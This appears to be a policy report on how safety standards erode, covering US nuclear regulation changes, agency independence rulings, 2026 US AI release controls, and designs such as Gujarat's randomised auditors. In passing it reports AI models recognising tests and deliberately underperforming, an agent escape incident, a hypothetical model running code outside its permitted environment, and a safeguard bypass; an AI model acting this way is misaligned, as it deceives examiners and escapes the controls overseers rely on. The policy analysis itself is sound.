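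Researchers can't easily check the model at low doses because cancer is so common. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers. To have a good chance of detecting the extra 0.05% that the model predicts from 1 rem, a study would need about 10 million exposed people and as many unexposed ones. For 10 rem, 100,000 in each group would be enough. Two large studies of radiation workers are reducing this uncertainty, and Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that their results so far support a linear link between dose and some cancers, even at low doses.

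Trump's order said that models of this kind "lack sound scientific basis" and told the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA. The NRC's July 2026 proposal kept the model, because the agency found no alternative with enough scientific support, but dropped ALARA. The agency argued that companies had come to treat "reasonably achievable" as "possible" and spent heavily to reduce tiny doses, partly because they feared penalties.

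The argument that radiation protection can be excessive has some merit. The NRC values one person-rem of avoided dose (one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten) at $5,200. At 0.0005 deaths per rem, that is about $10 million per death avoided, which is close to what other American agencies are willing to spend. The NRC says that companies' own benchmarks for this spending are generally well above its figure, and the extra money might save more lives elsewhere. Caution about radiation can also create other dangers. In *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026), Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, says that a worker in a full suit and respirator moves slowly and may suffer heat stress more harmful than a small dose of radiation.

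The NRC wants to replace ALARA with a series of fixed steps. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) explains that a company would have to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor those who might receive more than 0.5 rem. Below the 5 rem limit, it could decline to add further protection if it showed that the cost was too high.

### Is the NRC lowering the bar?

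Nieh says the NRC is raising the bar on clarity and "is not lowering the bar on our safety standards", according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The proposal leaves the dose limits unchanged and lets companies keep their current programmes. The NRC expects doses to remain far below the limits because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive.

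Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long criticised the NRC, responds that ALARA already lets companies weigh costs, so the NRC should improve it instead of abolishing it. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the NRC to keep the principle and clarify the word "reasonable", though she told McDermott she was open to being persuaded.

The table shows why leaving the dose limits unchanged only partly answers the concern. A worker exposed at the limit for a whole career would have a 10% added risk of fatal cancer, and ALARA has helped keep actual doses far below the limit. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of no more than 2 rem a year for workers. The NRC once declined to adopt that figure, partly because workers were already receiving less. That argument is much weaker if the NRC removes ALARA,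 which helped keep those doses low.

Parts of the proposal do allow higher doses. A worker could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year, as long as their five-year average stayed below the limit. Companies would have to consider corrective action when radioactive releases exposed a hypothetical person living at the edge of the site to 0.025 rem a year, up from 0.01. The NRC estimates that the added lifetime risk of fatal cancer at this threshold would rise from 4 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. Real neighbours live farther away and would receive much less. ASNT (2026), a society of materials inspectors, reports that an NRC official stressed at a public meeting in August that companies would still have to record and monitor their releases down to zero.

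The NRC expects savings of only about $10.5 million a year for industry and regulators together. If each person-rem is valued at $5,200, an extra 0.02 rem a year for each of 100,000 workers, or 2,000 person-rem in total, would roughly cancel those savings. The main benefit would have to come from new reactors. Nieh argues that their designers can't tell how much shielding the NRC will consider reasonable, and a fixed target might save them time and money that the estimate leaves out.

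In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to drop ALARA, and it still stands by the description of the principle it gave then. It has not since found that low doses are safer than it thought, and the new evidence it cites is about cost and uneven enforcement rather than risk. If doses rise, the change will therefore fit the definition of erosion fairly well, except for the releases, where the NRC has published the additional risk and asked for comments. If doses stay where they are, the critics will have been wrong about the effect. Dose records could show whether doses rise, but the NRC also proposes to collect fewer of them.

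### Where the rules stand

The order's deadline passed on 23 November 2026 with most of the major rules unfinished. The planned dates below come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which was current on 1 September. The dates for the advisory committee come from Gayed's *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (2026).

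| Subject of the rule | Published as a proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of Energy Department and military reactor tests | 2 April 2026 | Final version announced 22 October 2026 |
| Small reactors with comparably low risks | 1 May 2026 | Final version planned for 26 January 2027 |
| Environmental reviews | 7 July 2026 | Final version planned for 8 February 2027 |
| Radiation protection, including ALARA | 15 July 2026 | Final version planned for 17 February 2027 |
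| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | 16 July 2026 | Final version planned for 26 February 2027 |
| Role of the advisory committee | Issued directly as a final rule on 17 November 2026 | Takes effect 1 February 2027 unless serious objections force its withdrawal |

The NRC (2026) calls the licensing proposal its most comprehensive update for nuclear plants in decades. Builders could begin some early site work under a general licence, emergency planning zones could vary with a reactor's design, and licence renewals could last 40 years instead of 20. Some of these changes rest on long experience with fuels and materials. But a 40-year renewal also means that examiners would review the whole plant one fewer time.

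Trump's order is not the only cause of the recent change. In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, a separate licensing route for advanced reactors that Congress had asked for in 2019.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Hanson still seemed to have legal protection when Trump dismissed him. In Humphrey's Executor (1935), the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to bar presidents from firing the heads of some agencies without good cause. The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in Trump v. Slaughter on 29 June 2026. The case concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud. Trump had removed her because keeping her was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

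Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so officials who exercise it must answer to the president and be removable at will. The 1935 decision had treated the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts found that this no longer described an agency that writes and enforces rules, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had ignored precedent and taken it upon itself to settle one of the oldest debates in American history (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

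The NRC also writes rules, issues licences and punishes violations, so the decision almost certainly applies to it. Its members serve five-year terms, and one term ends each year. Without dismissals, a new president might have to wait until the third year to appoint a majority. Now a president can remove opponents on the first day, although the Senate must still confirm their replacements and no more than three members may belong to one party. This power can also influence commissioners who are never fired, because they know they could be.

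On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In Trump v. Cook, it ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, could keep her job while she challenged her dismissal. The majority relied on a tradition of independent national banks dating to the country's founding.

The practical argument for an independent central bank applies to safety regulators too. Cheap credit and fast approvals can both benefit a politician before an election, with any resulting inflation or accidents coming later. But the Court based its exception on history, and neither nuclear regulation nor AI regulation has a similar history. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026) says that the exception may be unique. Congress would therefore need other means to protect a new licensing body from dismissals.

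### Do insulated agencies last longer?

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that politicians who create an agency know their opponents will run the government one day, so they build in protections, even if these make the agency clumsy. David Lewis studied American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62% had not survived, and that a change of political control was one of the main causes. In a 2004 study, he found that agencies more insulated from the president lasted longer.

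Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) found the same pattern in federal domestic programmes created from 1971 onwards. A programme was more likely to be cut or ended when the party make-up of Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created it.

These findings support insulating agencies from political control, but less strongly than they seem to. Congress may insulate agencies that already have broad support, and those would last longer anyway. An agency's survival is also a poor measure of whether its safety standard has lasted. In data like Lewis's, the NRC would count as a success because it still exists and has its licensing powers, even though its rules are changing.

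In 2015 Jennifer Selin compared 50 structural features of 321 federal agencies and found that their independence has two separate dimensions, limits on who may lead an agency and limits on political review of its decisions. An agency can have many limits of one kind and few of the other. The NRC has become less independent in both respects since 2025, first through White House review of its rules and then through dismissals.

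### American AI policy from 2023 to 2026

The United States has no independent AI regulator. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Developers did not need the government's permission to release a model. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration considered such rules a barrier to American leadership in AI, and no new evidence had shown that powerful models were safer than officials had thought.

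The same administration then moved the other way. In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

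Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In mid-October the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a developer could share a model with a foreign government. The Information reported in early November that officials were refusing to release details.

Within 17 months, federal policy went from dropping a reporting requirement to taking finished models off the market, without a new law from Congress or a change of president. A standard that rests on executive discretion can therefore become stricter or looser even without an election. Elections add to the uncertainty, since the White House changed parties in six of the nine presidential elections from 1992 to 2024.

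This flexibility has some justification, because AI develops faster than Congress legislates and the Commerce Department could act within days. Officials may also have good reasons to keep details of a dangerous ability secret, but they could still publish the criteria and the procedure. As long as the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the withdrawal of Anthropic's models was strict or lenient, or whether the next developer had to meet the same criteria. Erosion would be nearly impossible to detect, because there is no written standard to compare the decisions with.

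### Change as democratic correction

Supporters of the nuclear changes say that elections are meant to let a government make such changes. Voters don't elect NRC commissioners, so if the commissioners make standards too strict, voters can correct them only through the politicians who appoint and oversee them. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, Smith (2026) stresses that the Court's ruling gives removal power to any president, so a later one can use it to tighten standards. Justice William Rehnquist made a similar point in the 1983 airbag case, writing that a change of administration is a reasonable basis for an agency to reconsider the costs and benefits of its rules.

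The government can also cite a 2024 law, passed 88 to 2 in the Senate and signed by Biden, that told the NRC to work efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* presents the order as carrying out that instruction. Refusing reactors also does harm, since coal and gas plants cause deadly air pollution. According to the order, only two of the reactors that the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. Lyman attributes this to cheap natural gas and a lack of financing, and calls the reforms an experiment that will show who is right.

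This is a strong argument, and a government that openly accepts somewhat more risk for more electricity is not eroding the standard. But in the 2024 law, Congress did not repeal the protection for commissioners or tell the NRC to drop ALARA. Officials who deny that the standard is changing also make it harder for voters to approve or reject the change.

Voters may not see the consequences in time either. If a reform doubled the yearly chance of a serious reactor accident from 0.1% to 0.2%, a president's four-year term would still have a better than 99% chance of ending without one. Voters would see the faster approvals long before the next election, but probably not the added danger. They can just as easily miss the harm done by excessive caution.

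## Which of these mechanisms would most threaten an AI licensing regime?

A mechanism threatens a licensing regime more if it works faster than the examiner can respond, if outsiders can't see it, if nobody can undo its effects, and if it disables the checks that would otherwise catch it. Speed matters more for AI than for most technologies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) puts AI capability cycles at weeks to quarters, while the credit cycles that bank regulators watch last years.

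By these criteria, information asymmetry is the greatest threat to a licensing regime set in law. A change of political leadership is a greater threat where licensing depends on the executive's discretion, and competition between countries is probably the greatest threat under an international ban with licensed exceptions.

### How AI differs from drugs and aircraft

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the approval of new drugs is a good model for AI. Drug approval combines compulsory tests with the power to refuse, and each strengthens the other. Companies test more than they would choose to because the regulator's standard is higher than their own, and a company that will need more approvals has reason to keep the regulator's trust. But the system works partly because the FDA can identify the product and the company, knows which harms to look for, and can see whether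 a test took place.

AI comes closest to meeting the condition about companies, because only a few can afford to train the most capable models. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that having a few large companies may make approval regulation more workable. Having so few also puts regulators and developers in closer contact. If three developers each submitted four models a year, the examiners would deal with the same three teams every month and would probably recruit from them.

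AI safety tests are much less mature than drug tests. Doctors have measured liver damage from drugs for decades, but AI examiners have no comparable list of harms and often no basis for assigning probabilities to them. They rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour but can only try what they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial institutions ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

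Customers can also change an AI model after approval by training it further or connecting it to new tools, and either change may give it abilities that the examiner never saw. Reports from thousands of patients add up to good evidence about a drug because every patient takes the same molecule, but an incident with one modified model may reveal little about another. Follow-up is weak even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research.

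Finally, the first serious accident with AI might be too large to learn from. American drug law grew stricter after disasters that left Congress able to respond. Carpenter and Ezell favour learning from lighter rules first, but they concede that the most severe harms may be hard to escape once they occur. Mehta points out that a central bank can lend money in a banking crisis, but no equivalent rescue exists once a misaligned AI system has spread.

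AI has had some smaller accidents, including the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Examiners can learn from these accidents only if they know the details. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, says companies' voluntary reports on such incidents have been insufficient.

### What *Certified Safe* answers

*Certified Safe* answers several of these doubts. Developers already follow similar stages of design, training, testing and release, so a regulator can require approval at each one. A security check before training reduces the risk of theft, which is a much smaller concern for a failed drug. The regulator can also recall a model that changes for the worse. Developers have a reason to volunteer safety information because they need the regulator's trust to get certified.

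This last answer is the weakest. The proposal is modeled on the FAA's procedure for approving aircraft designs, and it supports that choice by citing a record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad, but the FAA had approved the plane's design under this same procedure. Boeing needed the FAA's trust too, and its employees still played down MCAS. When approval depends on trust, a company has a reason to hide anything that might damage that trust.

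*Certified Safe* acknowledges several unsolved problems. Nobody has a complete list of requirements that would show a model to be safe. A developer could falsify results, use a model secretly inside the company or release a different model from the one the regulator approved. The number of applicants may not stay small, because smaller models are becoming more capable. One released in late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021 with a fortieth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The proposal is therefore more convincing on when to examine a model than on what evidence should be enough to approve it.

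### The case for each mechanism

The argument for capture as the main threat comes from *Law Proofing the Future*, which warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from technology may expose it to the "subtler and more enduring danger" of an agency that serves the industry. A new regime is especially vulnerable because its first rules settle what counts as evidence. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed a complete framework to Washington that would write several state AI laws into federal law, override the states, and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests models. If Congress adopted it, OpenAI would have designed much of its own evaluation.

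But capture usually takes years, and it leaves traces such as meetings, donations and drafts. AI companies also have powerful opponents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of schools, hospitals, banks and law firms, which could press a central regulator to be needlessly strict.

Carpenter and Ezell provide the best case for information asymmetry as the greatest threat. They judge that the greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. A gap in the evidence also weakens every other check, because judges, legislators and foreign regulators mostly see what the developer gave the examiner.

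One reply is that a law granting examiners full access to a model would remove much of the developer's advantage, because they could study the model more thoroughly than any drug can be studied. They could copy it, run a million tests in a day and look at its internal workings. Full access helps when the developer knows of a danger and the examiner doesn't, but not when neither of them knows. Mehta cites evidence that models can recognise some tests and deliberately do badly on them, which could hide a danger from both. If the examiner has to prove that a model is dangerous, the developer benefits when neither of them knows.

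Barkett and colleagues see normalization as a serious threat. They note that several researchers who left leading developers have described standards eroding as successive releases caused no visible problems. Normalization would also happen faster with AI. NASA took almost five years to complete the 24 safe shuttle flights that preceded the Challenger disaster, while a body that licensed 12 models a year would have 24 precedents after two years. Still, an examiner who suspects drift can go back to the original requirement if there is a written record of it.

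Competition gives the other mechanisms much of their force because it gives lobbyists and politicians their best argument. Anthropic cited its rivals when it dropped its general promise to pause. In June 2026 Stratfor, a geopolitical forecasting firm, warned that limits on American releases could hand Chinese companies a victory. Users have alternatives to American models. An article in Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

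That share partly reflects low prices and doesn't show that Chinese models are the most capable. Regulators also don't always compete by lowering their standards. Carpenter and Ezell note that European countries once required weaker evidence for new drugs than the United States did, but later moved towards the American standard. They also think, however, that common standards matter more for AI, because its dangers can spread across borders more easily than a drug's.

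A change of political leadership can affect a licensing regime within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and withdrew two models worldwide that night. A government with that power could approve a dangerous model just as quickly. Mehta considers any framework fragile if it rests on a single executive instrument, and notes that even mature rules change with politics. In 2023, American regulators tightened the process for designating financial companies as systemically important, and a 2026 proposal would partly reverse that. Voters can usually see such changes, and a later government can undo them, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

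| Mechanism | Speed | Visibility | Can a later examiner undo it? | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Years | Partly visible in lobbying and drafts | Yes, with new rules or staff | Makes the examiner sympathetic |
| Information asymmetry | Immediate, on each application | Very low | Only if the developer can recall the model | Deprives all of them of evidence |
| Normalization | A few releases | Clear only in comparison with the original rule | Yes, though earlier licences remain | Changes what counts as a warning |
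| Competition | Months | High, since people openly cite it | Not by one country alone | Gives each a reason to yield |
| Change of leadership | Hours to months | High, unless decisions are secret | Yes, except for models already released | Can remove the examiners |

### What starts the pressure and what hides it

Competition, capture and changes of leadership create pressure to lower standards, while information asymmetry and normalization mostly keep people from noticing that standards have fallen. Suppose pressure weakens half of all licensing decisions, and outsiders notice 90% of these lapses. Then 5% of all decisions are unnoticed lapses. If competition intensified until pressure weakened every decision, that figure would rise to 10%. If pressure still weakened half of decisions but outsiders noticed only half of the lapses, it would rise to 25%.

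Loss of visibility does more damage in this example because visibility was good to begin with. Noticing a lapse helps only if somebody can act on it. Many people noticed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but none of them could enforce the promise. A licensing body can refuse a license, so missing evidence does more harm to a licensing regime than to a voluntary pledge.

Information asymmetry is therefore the greatest threat to a licensing regime set in law. Competition comes second because it works within months and no country can remove it alone. A change of leadership is a close third. A president can now dismiss most agency heads at will, but courts can still enforce the written law. Normalization ranks fourth because a fixed written limit would expose it. Capture ranks last because it is the slowest, though it may matter most while legislators are still writing the first rules.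 This ranking is a judgement, and a single catastrophic release under a careless government would overturn it.

### A licence for a drug-discovery system

Suppose a country bans superintelligence and requires a licence for any other large model. A company applies for a licence for what it describes, perhaps sincerely, as a narrow drug-discovery system. The model predicts how molecules behave, reads scientific papers, writes code to analyse data and plans laboratory experiments. But reading, coding and planning are general skills, so a model good enough at them to run a drug programme might also be able to run an AI research programme.

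How a company describes its model may decide how strictly the model is examined. If the company calls it a drug discovery tool, an examiner would ask whether drug discovery is safe under a law that regulates uses, but would ask what else the model can do under a law that regulates models. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as organisations instead, which would make the description of any one model less important.

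On the first application, information asymmetry would matter most. The company might submit excellent results on drug toxicity and nothing on hacking or AI research, perhaps because it never tested those skills. The examiner could test the model on 200 tasks outside medicine. If the model is dangerously good at 1% of these tasks, the examiner has an 87% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). But the company may have trained the model to decline anything unrelated to drugs. The model would then fail all 200 tasks while still having the skills, and a customer might make them usable again with a little more training.

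Capture could have affected the decision years earlier. If companies persuaded officials to define a narrow system by its intended purpose, the examiner may have no authority to test what else the system can do. Competition adds urgency if a company abroad is about to launch a similar system, and a government that has promised new cures may allow only 60 days for the review. Normalization has less influence at this stage because there are no precedents, although the examiner may compare the model with older programs that predicted protein shapes and were in fact narrow.

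A year later the company applies to renew the licence. It has connected the model to laboratory robots and trained it further on materials science and software, and each change made it better at finding drugs. Normalization is now the main danger. The model once ran code outside its permitted environment, but the company fixed the fault, the examiner accepted the fix and no harm followed. Only the company has the full usage records, so the examiner can't tell how much of the work still concerns drugs. Hospitals and patients' groups now rely on the system and lobby for renewal alongside the company. If the examiner refuses, customers will move to a competitor. If a new government has cut the inspection staff, the examiner may have time to read only the company's summary.

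The next applicant offers a research assistant for chemistry, biology and computer science. Its lawyers cite the first licence and ask for equal treatment, which is fair if the two systems are alike. Competition is strongest at this stage, because every developer wants to sell in a market that one company has already entered. They all gain from a broad definition of "narrow", so companies that usually disagree can lobby for it together. The applicant can also leave out evidence that the examiner did not require of the first applicant. Ministers who refuse will have to explain why they favoured the first company. After several licences, the exception may cover systems that carry out AI research, the work most likely to produce superintelligence, even though the wording of the ban has not changed.

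### Three kinds of regime

A licensing statute gives the examiner a written criterion and lets the applicant or a critic challenge the decision in court. This would protect the drug-discovery decision from a minister's interference better than it would protect it from missing evidence, because a judge can check whether the examiner considered everything in the file but will not test the model for abilities the file doesn't mention. Statutes are also slow to change. Congress could exempt the licensing body from some ordinary procedures so that it keeps up with AI, but the body could then lower its requirements as quickly as it raised them.

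Where the executive has discretion, its wishes can become the standard. The American review of new models is the nearest example. Ball, a former White House adviser who has since joined OpenAI, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. The review period is also easy to shorten. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* reports that the proposed period was 90 days, but the order the president signed set it at 30.

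Such a review can serve both companies and politicians. According to an analysis in Just Security, the order empowers the industry and the White House together. In the drug-discovery case, a company on good terms with the president could get its licence without any public argument about what "narrow" means.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the American order's plan for a government benchmark to measure when a model crosses a dangerous threshold is a stronger basis for oversight than President Biden's order provided. But the benchmarking process is classified, so outsiders couldn't tell if officials moved the threshold.

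An international ban with licensed exceptions would have different weak points. In the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), countries promise not to build superintelligence or permit activities that materially advance towards it. Some systems that stay far from superintelligence could be acceptable, but only under international supervision and in countries that join. The drug-discovery company would have to show that its model is far from superintelligence, which is hard because nobody knows how near superintelligence is.

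Competition is the main threat to such a treaty. Each government would want its own companies' systems to qualify, and it could interpret the exception generously without openly breaking the agreement. If ten countries issue their own licences and each has an independent 2% chance a year of approving a system that should be banned, the chance that at least one does so is 18% in a year and 64% over five years. International inspectors could reduce this risk, but only if they examined the systems themselves. If they relied on national reports, a company could mislead its government and the government could mislead the other members.

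A country can also leave a treaty, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. A new generation of AI models can appear in that time.

### Arbitrary licensing and blocked systems

Some critics fear the licensing power itself more than its erosion. Mehta warns that officials could use safety reports to spy on companies' abilities, demand secret access to models or punish developers that have fallen out of favour. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a hypothetical government that secretly gives one party's national committee the latest model before an election and denies it to the other's.

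The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows why these fears are hard to settle. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House's top AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein also reports Anthropic's response that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also reveal. The government reportedly planned no similar controls on models with comparable abilities. The defense secretary, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the order.

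The Center for American Progress strongly criticises the administration but accepts that the order may have been legitimate. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Ball objects that officials imposed the controls with about 90 minutes' notice. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of proportionate remedies and of a trusted, standard process for judging such risks.

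Even an impartial licensing body would block some useful systems. Suppose one application in 20 is for a dangerous model, and the tests flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 20 applications, the body would on average refuse 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about two-thirds of its refusals would be mistakes. Those mistakes are worth accepting if a dangerous model does more than about twice as much harm as a safe one does good (1.9/0.9 = 2.1), and a catastrophe would do far more harm than that. But if a refused drug-discovery model was safe, patients would suffer from the refusal, and their stories would add to the pressure to loosen the standards.

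Arbitrary strictness also makes erosion easier, because an official who can refuse a model without giving reasons can also approve one without giving any. On 8 July, less than four weeks after the order against Anthropic, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The administration published no criteria for either decision.

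## Which institutional designs have kept standards from slipping?

Legislators have tried many ways to keep safety standards from slipping, but researchers have rarely tested them in controlled experiments. The best test was in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the people who checked factories for pollution depended on those factories for their income.

### Random auditors in Gujarat

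Since 1996 a court order has required many of Gujarat's most polluting plants to commission a yearly audit from a private firm. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

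*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers changed these incentives with the board's help in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to follow new rules. Each of these plants was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The difference of 17,500 rupees was nearly three-quarters of what the other plants paid for an audit.

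Duflo and colleagues found that under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when 59% actually did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring better firms.

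Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. This result is less certain than the one on honesty, because a few plants with extreme readings account for much of it. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, since those plants had long records of violations.

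The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, apparently because honest reports changed a plant's behaviour only if the board was likely to act on them. The board threatened to close a plant or disconnected its power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it exceeded ten times the limit.

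The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The changes also reinforce one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take money from the plant. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers, as it does among competing certifiers elsewhere.

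Gujarat then adopted the reform without one of its main parts. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced guidelines that required both random assignment and rechecking. The board introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. But 3ie, which helped to fund the study, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that on-site rechecking had still not begun four years later. Officials gave no reason. 3ie suggests the board may have lacked staff or money, or existing auditors may have resisted.

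In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits. The rules require random assignment of auditors but leave fees to later guidelines. They also include audits assigned by a project's developer among an auditor's tasks, without explaining how that fits with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could damage the auditors' credibility. Safeguards against erosion can also weaken over time, and rechecking is easy to drop because it costs money every year and embarrasses people when it finds problems.

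### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

Gujarat's board wanted accurate reports, but an agency that also promotes the industry it regulates has a reason not to want them. From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage nuclear power and protect the public from it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which succeeded it as regulator, calls these duties "in many respects inseparable and incompatible."

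In late 1970 and early 1971, the Atomic Energy Commission's researchers tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long. They let the cooling water escape through a break and injected more. About 90% of the new water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. Nobody had expected this result, though it did not prove that real cooling systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways. According to the NRC's history of the period, the commission tried to keep the tests secret, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, it was seeking President Nixon's support for the fast breeder, a new type of reactor, and had already diverted money from safety research to that project.

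By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that one agency should promote it and another regulate it, and Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work as a separate regulator on 19 January 1975. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) traces the promotional work to today's Energy Department and reports that both agencies survived efforts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

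The first results of creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were disappointing. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found the new regulator "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not put safety first. The NRC could label a problem common to many plants "generic" and then license each plant without solving it. Shortly before the accident, the plant's main inspector completed an inspection by reading records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment. Industry opposition had also delayed a requirement for better instruments to diagnose accidents.

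Congress gave the regulator a new mandate, but most of its staff came from the old commission and kept their habits. Creating a separate regulator removes officials' duty to promote the industry, but it does not provide inspectors or change officials' outlook. Nor does it protect commissioners from a government that wants more reactors, now that a president can dismiss them at will.

### Japan's regulator before and after Fukushima

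Until 2012, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have prevented. The inquiry found that the agency and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power.

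The inquiry's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, criticised letting the same bureaucracy promote and regulate nuclear power, but he blamed obedience and a reluctance to question authority more. He wrote that other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same. If he was right, moving the regulator to another ministry would not be enough.

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened in September 2012 under the environment ministry, with five commissioners and a rule meant to stop its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. It has been much stricter than its predecessor. It made every existing reactor meet new standards before restarting, and by the end of 2024 only 14 of the country's 54 pre-accident reactors had restarted. In 2019 it refused to give power companies more time to build backup control centres against terrorist attacks, so a reactor at Sendai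 had to shut down in March 2020. In November 2024 it rejected an application for the first time. It kept the burden of proof on the applicant, refusing to approve the Tsuruga 2 reactor because the owner could not rule out an active fault beneath it.

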